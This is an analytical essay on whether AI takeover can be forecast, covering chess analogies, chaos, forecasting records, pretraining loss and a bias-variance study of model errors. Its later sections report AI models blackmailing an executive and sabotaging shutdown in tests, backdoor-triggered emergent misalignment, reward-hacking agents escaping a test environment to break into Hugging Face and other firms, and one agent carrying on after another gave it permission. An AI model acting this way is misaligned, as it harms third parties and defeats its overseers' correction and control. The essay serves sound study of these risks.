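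Defenders can also say that their argument doesn't require most AI systems to seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent doing so is more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances could matter if there were many such agents. If each of 1,000 separately trained systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking control of the world, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

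But that one system would face 999 others, which might help people stop it. The danger is greater if the systems are copies of a single model. The chance that any of them seeks power would then be closer to one in a thousand than to 63%, but if one did, the rest would probably side with it.

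## Whether outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

People who expect a takeover by default agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's individual moves, but they claim to foresee the result. If they can, being unable to predict the moves matters much less, because knowing that a disaster is coming is reason enough to stop, even without knowing how it would happen.

### The chess argument

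MIRI's usual illustration is the chess program Stockfish. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could not predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them but could easily predict that it would win. They expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world. The smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

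Chess ratings can be used to predict a player's average score against an opponent without predicting either player's moves. Under the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
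| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A chess player rated 800 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. If the weaker player can guess each of the opponent's moves half the time, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. The weaker player can still be nearly certain of losing.

However, the formula predicts the next game using ratings based on many earlier results, and there are no earlier contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

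An opponent whose moves are hard to predict will not necessarily win. Yudkowsky imagines estimating, for every chess position, how likely the former world champion Garry Kasparov is to make each possible move. A computer then picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows Kasparov chooses moves in order to win.

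Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a machine less competent than people could still baffle them by searching among options they find hard to think about. So an unexpected action by an AI is, by itself, poor evidence that the AI could defeat anyone.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. One reader compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C. People can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on whenever the room gets too cold.

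### If nobody knows the goal

The forecast about the airport depends on knowing where the driver wants to go, but MIRI's argument begins with the claim that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. A passenger who knows only that the driver is excellent can predict only that the car will end up wherever the driver wants to go. A spectator who didn't know whether a brilliant chess program was trying to win or trying to lose, like the one in Carlsmith's example, could predict a one-sided game but not which side would win.

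MIRI fills this gap with instrumental convergence, the argument that nearly any goal would lead an AI to take the same dangerous intermediate steps. The forecast therefore needs two probabilities, the chance q that an AI tries to take control from people and the chance s that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of a takeover by that AI is q × s.

Evidence from chess supports a high value for s. If s is 0.99, the chance of takeover is 89% when q is 0.9, but only 5% when q is 0.05. Greater intelligence makes s more certain, but people can predict the outcome only if they already have a good estimate of q. MIRI and Thorstad disagree mainly about q, and evidence from chess cannot settle that disagreement.

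Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* suggests three ways to predict something about a mind whose plans nobody could follow, and together they are a partial answer to Vinge:

- If designers can reliably give an AI a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- If people make an AI by copying a human mind, it may keep human motives.
- Even if people know nothing about its final goal, they can expect it to pursue means that are useful for almost any goal.

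Nobody can yet do what the first requires. The second does not strictly apply to today's language models, which are not copies of anyone's brain, although Amodei offers a looser version of it when he claims that they absorb humanlike personas from human writing. The third is instrumental convergence again, and the same doubts apply, including Amodei's distrust of arguments from first principles.

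Physics also allows some predictions. A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light or run without energy, whatever its goals. So Vinge's wall is not completely opaque, but people could not work out from such general predictions whether they would survive.

### If nobody knows all the rules

A spectator who knows the rules of chess knows every move Stockfish is allowed to make. People know much less about what is possible in the world. Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of an air conditioner to the 11th century. Even if people then could build it, they would be surprised when cold air came out, because the machine relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that they had not discovered.

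Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to expect the smarter side to win, since it would have more ways of winning than the other side could guard against. But it also makes his forecast less certain. He does not know whether a superintelligence would have as many useful laws of nature left to discover as people in the 11th century had, or how long it would need to turn new laws into working machines.

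### Games with a handicap

Chess players start with equal forces, but a rogue AI would start without factories, soldiers or technicians, as Lee points out. The closest comparison in chess is an "odds" game, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Strong human players have played many odds games against the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an 18-game match between the chess program and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The program started each game without one of its knights, a handicap this version was specially trained for. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

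A later version started without a rook, a larger handicap, and played fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most games allowed each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. The program won 39, drew 11 and lost nine, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). By the Elo formula, that score of 75% means that even without the rook, the program was about 195 points stronger than its opponents.

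These results should worry anyone who thinks that a head start in resources makes people safe. But there is a limit, because a program left with only its king cannot checkmate anyone, however well it plays. Between those extremes, a forecaster has to know both which side is smarter and how much the missing pieces are worth to predict the winner.

Leela's developers can estimate the size of a chess handicap from experience. If a particular missing pawn counts as 1, they put a missing knight at about 3, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much intelligence would make up for a lack of power stations. An AI's handicap might also shrink before any contest began, since people may ask AI systems to run their factories, as Carlsmith expects.

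*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* also explains that extra thinking time helps the weaker player much more than the player who gives up the piece. A grandmaster who loses a three-minute game badly might do well in a three-hour one. The same may be true of a conflict with AI, in which case slow progress would help people even if the gap in intelligence stayed the same. But a machine that thought ten thousand times faster than people would have plenty of time to think while they had almost none.

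Odds games may make either side look stronger than it would be in a real conflict. The player who compiled *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a set of results from games on the website Lichess, thinks the figures are biased in the program's favour. But human players can also use trial and error to find openings in which the program's handicap is decisive, whereas people could not try again after a successful takeover.

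### What chaos puts out of reach

In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, note that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

Greater intelligence would extend a weather forecast surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more accurately would add about twenty days. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so even a superintelligence could not extend the forecast indefinitely.

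Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the human brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable in principle. A superintelligence might therefore find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Individual nerve cells can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects a person's behaviour.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. We can predict that July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, though in messier systems the statistics may change in ways nobody can foresee.

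Readers of the essay objected that an AI does not have to predict events far ahead if it can keep correcting its course. People cannot forecast next month's weather, so they build houses that withstand a wide range of conditions. Good pinball players keep the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path. People also manipulate others without an exact model of their victims' brains.

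This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible, but it assumes that the AI can watch what happens and respond. One reader suggested that if influence over a person needed constant adjustment, a nature retreat might break it. People can also adjust, so the AI would have to do it faster or better than they did. A plan that had to work without corrections, such as one that relied on secretly influencing an election years ahead, would be much more exposed to accidents.

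AI Impacts disagrees with the claim that people helped by narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. It concludes that chaos may make the gap in skill smaller than people expect, but does not bring it close to zero.

Chaos also affects forecasts of an AI takeover, but an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. A pinball's path is hard to calculate, yet the ball eventually falls into the hole at the bottom. Takeover would be predictable in the same way if nearly every path to superintelligence led to it, regardless of wars and elections along the way. If several outcomes were possible, a small accident, such as which company finished first, could decide between them. Knowing that the machine would be brilliant is not enough to tell whether one outcome or several are possible.

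### How good forecasts of capability have been

Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence yet, but people have been predicting the progress of AI for decades. An older study, *How We're Predicting AI*, found that no group of forecasters stood out, and that people tended to say AI was 15 to 25 years away.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

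| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
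| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

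Forecasters did better on the economy. Most correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or total output by now. So they could be badly wrong about what AI would be able to do and still be right about how much it would change daily life in the short run.

These misses are partly connected, because one wrong guess about the pace of AI progress could produce errors on many tests at once. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

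The AI Futures Project has revised its dates particularly sharply. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

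Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision to their timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They think their model was probably wrong and list possible reasons, though unlikely events do sometimes happen. METR's estimate is also quite uncertain, so later evidence could move the dates back again.

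MIRI could reply that a wrong date does not refute a forecast of the result. Someone who sees water pouring into a boat can predict that it will sink without knowing when. This is a fair defence, but people recognise a sinking boat because many boats have sunk, and there is no similar record for superintelligence. The timing also matters, since a government that expects superintelligence in 2050 will prepare differently from one that expects it in 2027.

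### What loss curves can predict

Some of the most reliable forecasts in AI have been of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As developers add computing power and data, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve. In a typical case, ten times the computing power might reduce the loss by a tenth, and another tenfold increase might reduce what remains by another tenth. Developers can therefore train small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text.

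*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's record of this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use the measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Loss can also be expressed as *perplexity*, the number of equally likely options a model is effectively choosing between. If the figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

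The smooth curves may still hold, because they relate loss to computing power and data, whereas METR plotted its results against the date. They don't predict when a company will build a larger computer or find a better training method. A curve that helps an engineer plan the next model can therefore be a poor guide for a government planning the next five years.

The break could have a less dramatic explanation than a sudden burst of AI-driven research. The LessWrong user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model the company finished in about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog of ordinary improvements could have caused the break when OpenAI finally used them together. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation should have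 to be more convincing.

The measurement may also be at fault. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data.

Two broader indexes of capability do not show the same break. METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

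Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave out much of what people want to know about its capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar losses, but the later model is far more capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

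In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss a large increase in capability.

Capability trends can also shift when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that three sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration, perhaps because models had only five attempts and no outside tools. A straight-line forecast from earlier results would have underestimated progress on the other three.

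Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. He is also one of the most confident forecasters of the final outcome. These positions are consistent because he claims to know where the process ends, not what happens along the way. But his comment means that success in predicting loss cannot count as evidence for his forecast.

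### Capability and conduct

Predicting what a model can do is different from predicting what it will do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can break into computer networks, but not whether it would do so without permission. In the earlier calculation, capability tests help people estimate s, the chance that an attempted takeover would succeed, but are little help in estimating q, the chance that an AI would attempt one.

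Forecasts of how an AI will behave may also be harder to correct than forecasts of what it can do. When people underestimated AI at mathematics, the next model's test results exposed the mistake within months. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment, published in November 2026, in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

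AI capabilities have mostly arrived sooner than forecasters expected, which makes it more plausible that people will soon face systems able to defeat them. There is no comparable record for AI behavior. Nobody has a trend to extrapolate from today's models to the aims of a superintelligence, so anyone who confidently forecasts takeover has to base their value for q on an argument about training and goals.

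## What the failures of present systems show

An AI system that pursued the same wrong goal every time would create the risk of the kind of contest MIRI describes, while one that went wrong in a different way each time would be more like a badly run chemical plant. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but researchers can check which pattern the mistakes of today's systems follow. In 2026 they also had real incidents to study, because several companies' models attacked outside organisations during tests.

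### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. To find out, they measured how much of several models' error was consistent and how much was inconsistent. For example, if a model is asked the same multiple-choice question thirty times and the right answer is C, answering B every time is a consistent error, while varying among A, B and D is an inconsistent one.

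They used a standard formula from statistics:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

*Bias* is the distance between the average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely the answers spread around their own average. If the temperature is 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 23 and then 25, the average reading is 24, so the bias is 4 and its square is 16. Each reading is one degree from the average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is 17, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that compares probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

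They define *error-incoherence* as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means a model repeats the same mistakes, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency. The thermometer scores 1/17, or about 0.06, because it is nearly always wrong in the same direction.

The measure describes the mix of errors and not their number, which can be confusing. The table compares two imaginary models.

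| | Error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Stronger model | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The stronger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is three times as high, only because its bias fell much further than its variance did. A rise in error-incoherence therefore does not mean that a model has become more erratic.

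### What happens when models think longer or get bigger

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes. The models fixed bugs in real software and answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. In most tests, each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

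The clearest result is that, on every task, inconsistency made up a larger share of a model's error as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent in their errors.

Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the errors that remained became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the remaining errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy.

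An experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears more directly on the takeover argument. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. MIRI fears the opposite order, in which an AI becomes very good at reaching goals before it has the right one. But all the training examples moved towards the right target, so these models had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal.

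Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. Averaging four answers from the stronger model in the table would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.0075 and leave its bias unchanged, so its error-incoherence would drop from 0.75 to about 0.43. Averaging works for exam questions, but it does not help much once an agent has deleted a database, because further attempts would not restore the data.

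In a summary they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, this supports the view that the core danger is unpredictability. But they make an exception for bad goals that developers accidentally reward. As models improve, other kinds of error may shrink, leaving an AI that competently does what its training rewarded rather than what anyone wanted. They therefore recommend more research on *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly.

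### What the measure leaves out

Critics of the study object that a consistent exam mistake is very different from a dangerous aim. A broken program that answers B to every question is coherent by the study's measure, but harmless. An expert at rock-paper-scissors has to be unpredictable, so they may look inconsistent even though they are trying to win every game.

Correct answers also don't show what a model would do with power. The study's tests would detect a secret plan only if they caught the AI carrying it out. In that case, defenders of the study can argue, the AI would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. But if the AI behaved well whenever people measured it, as MIRI expects, the tests would record hardly any error of either kind.

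The result about length also shouldn't be very surprising. Hard tasks cause more slips, so the share of inconsistent errors will rise unless consistent errors rise just as fast. Suppose bias² stays at 0.02 while variance goes from 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.18 on hard ones. Error-incoherence then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the model's consistent errors are no larger.

Comparing attempts at the same question removes much, but not all, of this problem. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's possible answers look plausible, whereas a long one could lead to any of them. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so it is doubtful that thinking longer in itself makes a model less consistent.

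The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 often failed in scattered ways on long tasks, but weak evidence about the aims of a superintelligence, since companies are working hard to build agents that can stick to a task for weeks. Even scattered failures could be dangerous in large numbers. If one run in a thousand caused harm, a company that launched a million runs could expect about a thousand harmful ones.

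### Blackmail in a made-up company

When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Other researchers have tested how models act when someone is about to switch them off.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80%.

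In Anthropic's tests, some models resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement by a system with the same goal. This looks like self-preservation, but a language model trained on thousands of thrillers could simply be continuing the story. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and an executive's affair was a rather obvious prompt for blackmail.

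In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only role-playing in an obvious fiction. It also suggests that a model might behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Anthropic reports that newer Claude models hardly ever blackmail anyone in these scenarios. That is encouraging, but developers now know the scenarios well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game the tests.

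### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of basic maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. The models had orders to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but nobody had told them which order took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

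Palisade then ran a much larger set of tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and tried many different wordings. Clearer instructions usually reduced interference, but some models kept interfering, in up to 97% of runs. Models resisted more when the prompt mentioned that they would never run again.

The two teams disagree more about the cause than the behaviour. Training rewards models for finishing tasks, so a model may treat a shutdown like any other obstacle. Defenders of the takeover argument can accept this explanation, because Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either. But that robot would press the button whatever anyone told it, unless someone changed its objective. Most of these models stopped resisting when they got a clear instruction, which suggests that finishing the task was not their only aim. The effect of telling a model that it will never run again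 fits better with Amodei's idea that models take on characters from human writing.

These experiments are evidence that models sometimes treat shutdown as something to avoid, which the theorems on power-seeking could not establish for trained systems. The experiments don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether a model would make long-term plans to avoid shutdown.

### A result that researchers had not foreseen

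In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a failure they named *emergent misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, a well-behaved model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The examples did not explain the flaws or mention ethics. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but its answers to unrelated questions also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders and dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way.

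The flawed code alone did not cause this. In another version of the experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and a model trained on these examples stayed well behaved. It seems to have mattered whether the examples showed someone being helpful or secretly doing harm.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. They had failed to predict a kind of behaviour, not just its details. Tests can also miss such behaviour. The team trained one model that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

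Researchers made progress on the problem once they knew about it. OpenAI found a pattern inside the affected models that it associated with villainous characters, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. The effect was unpredictable in 2024 and partly understood by the end of 2025. Discovering a problem first and studying it later is acceptable when the surprise is an offensive chatbot, but Irving worries that the first surprise from a superintelligence may leave nobody time to study it.

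Emergent misalignment gives less support to the idea of a steady wrong goal, because most of the model's answers were still normal and it did not follow a plan from one conversation to the next. However, it is a reason to doubt that misalignment will stay narrow, as in Thorstad's example of an AI that slightly overvalues green tea, because a small fault in training changed the model's behaviour on questions unrelated to code.

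### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills at the time, so it had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

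The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for answers on other organisations' systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised collaboration between 7 and 13 July.

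That figure comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They looked mainly at one week and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had investigated and responded.

OpenAI blames the agents' tendency to cheat for reward, refuse to give up, communicate without permission and adopt other agents' goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely stopped even when a task looked impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

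Much of the hacking was also pointless. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their answers, because they had read that it also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents did not act as a unified group. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to join in, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and the first agent carried on as if a person had given permission.

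So the incident does not fit neatly into either of the patterns that Hägele and colleagues describe. Individual agents were inconsistent, and many of their actions made no sense even as cheating. But across hundreds of separate runs they consistently tried to pass the test by any means, as one would expect from the accidentally rewarded goals for which Hägele and colleagues make an exception. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it. The inconsistency mattered less because the agents could communicate, so once one found a way in, the others could use it.

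### Similar cases at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected, so none of them had broken out of the environment.

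The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. A newer research model stopped after working out that its target was real.

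In July, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence so that it can carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

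In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed, and it reported the case in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such cases are rare. But Anthropic looked for this kind of incident only after another company's models made the news, and two of the first three victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third when it published its report.

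In a similar case, Meta announced in August that a model had hacked another company after a testing partner accidentally gave it internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The partner, Irregular, also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters, as cited by Shepparton News, that the Meta incident was the same fault and not an escape.

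Google had three cases of its own and said that its model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. Google had known about the cases since July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked in September (Willison, 2026). It thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm.

Another case is harder to blame on confusion. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, including pressuring a real software developer. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may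 have detected that they were being watched, which would make their good behaviour much less reassuring.

### Testing an explanation

Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to its incidents. Developers train models on huge numbers of tasks, some of which reward cheating or are impossible without it. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

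To test its explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew the model could cheat on. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several released Anthropic models did not misbehave as much.

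This is a success for prediction. In 2025, researchers were surprised that a narrow fault in training could spread so widely, and by August 2026 Anthropic could cause the effect on purpose and suggest how to prevent it. However, Anthropic was explaining a type of incident that had already happened, and it had chosen 80 bad tasks, whereas normal training would mix bad tasks with good ones. The company does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

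### What each camp can claim from the incidents

People who expect a takeover can point to small-scale instrumental convergence in present systems. Agents gained unauthorised access to computers because it helped them towards a goal. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to seek that access, and some even stopped working on their own tasks to collect information and credentials that might be useful to the group later.

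However, the agents had the very narrow goal of passing a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting control over anything. Sceptics such as Grace can fairly say that an agent can pursue a task persistently and recklessly for a week without having any goal beyond it. Defenders of the takeover argument would answer that a more capable agent with an equally narrow goal might do far more damage while pursuing it.

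People predicted this kind of behaviour fairly well, but not when, where or how it would happen. Fortune (2026) notes that safety researchers had been warning about such things for years, and in 2021 Carlsmith had described models breaking out of test environments. Those who blame unpredictability can say that nobody foresaw the incident itself, including the company that built the models and set the test. OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what it meant.

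The incidents also support the view that missing rules are to blame, since the companies had reduced their safeguards and did not need outside approval for the tests. OpenAI found afterwards that its normal setup for ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests, and that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Whether the companies broke any existing law is still in dispute.

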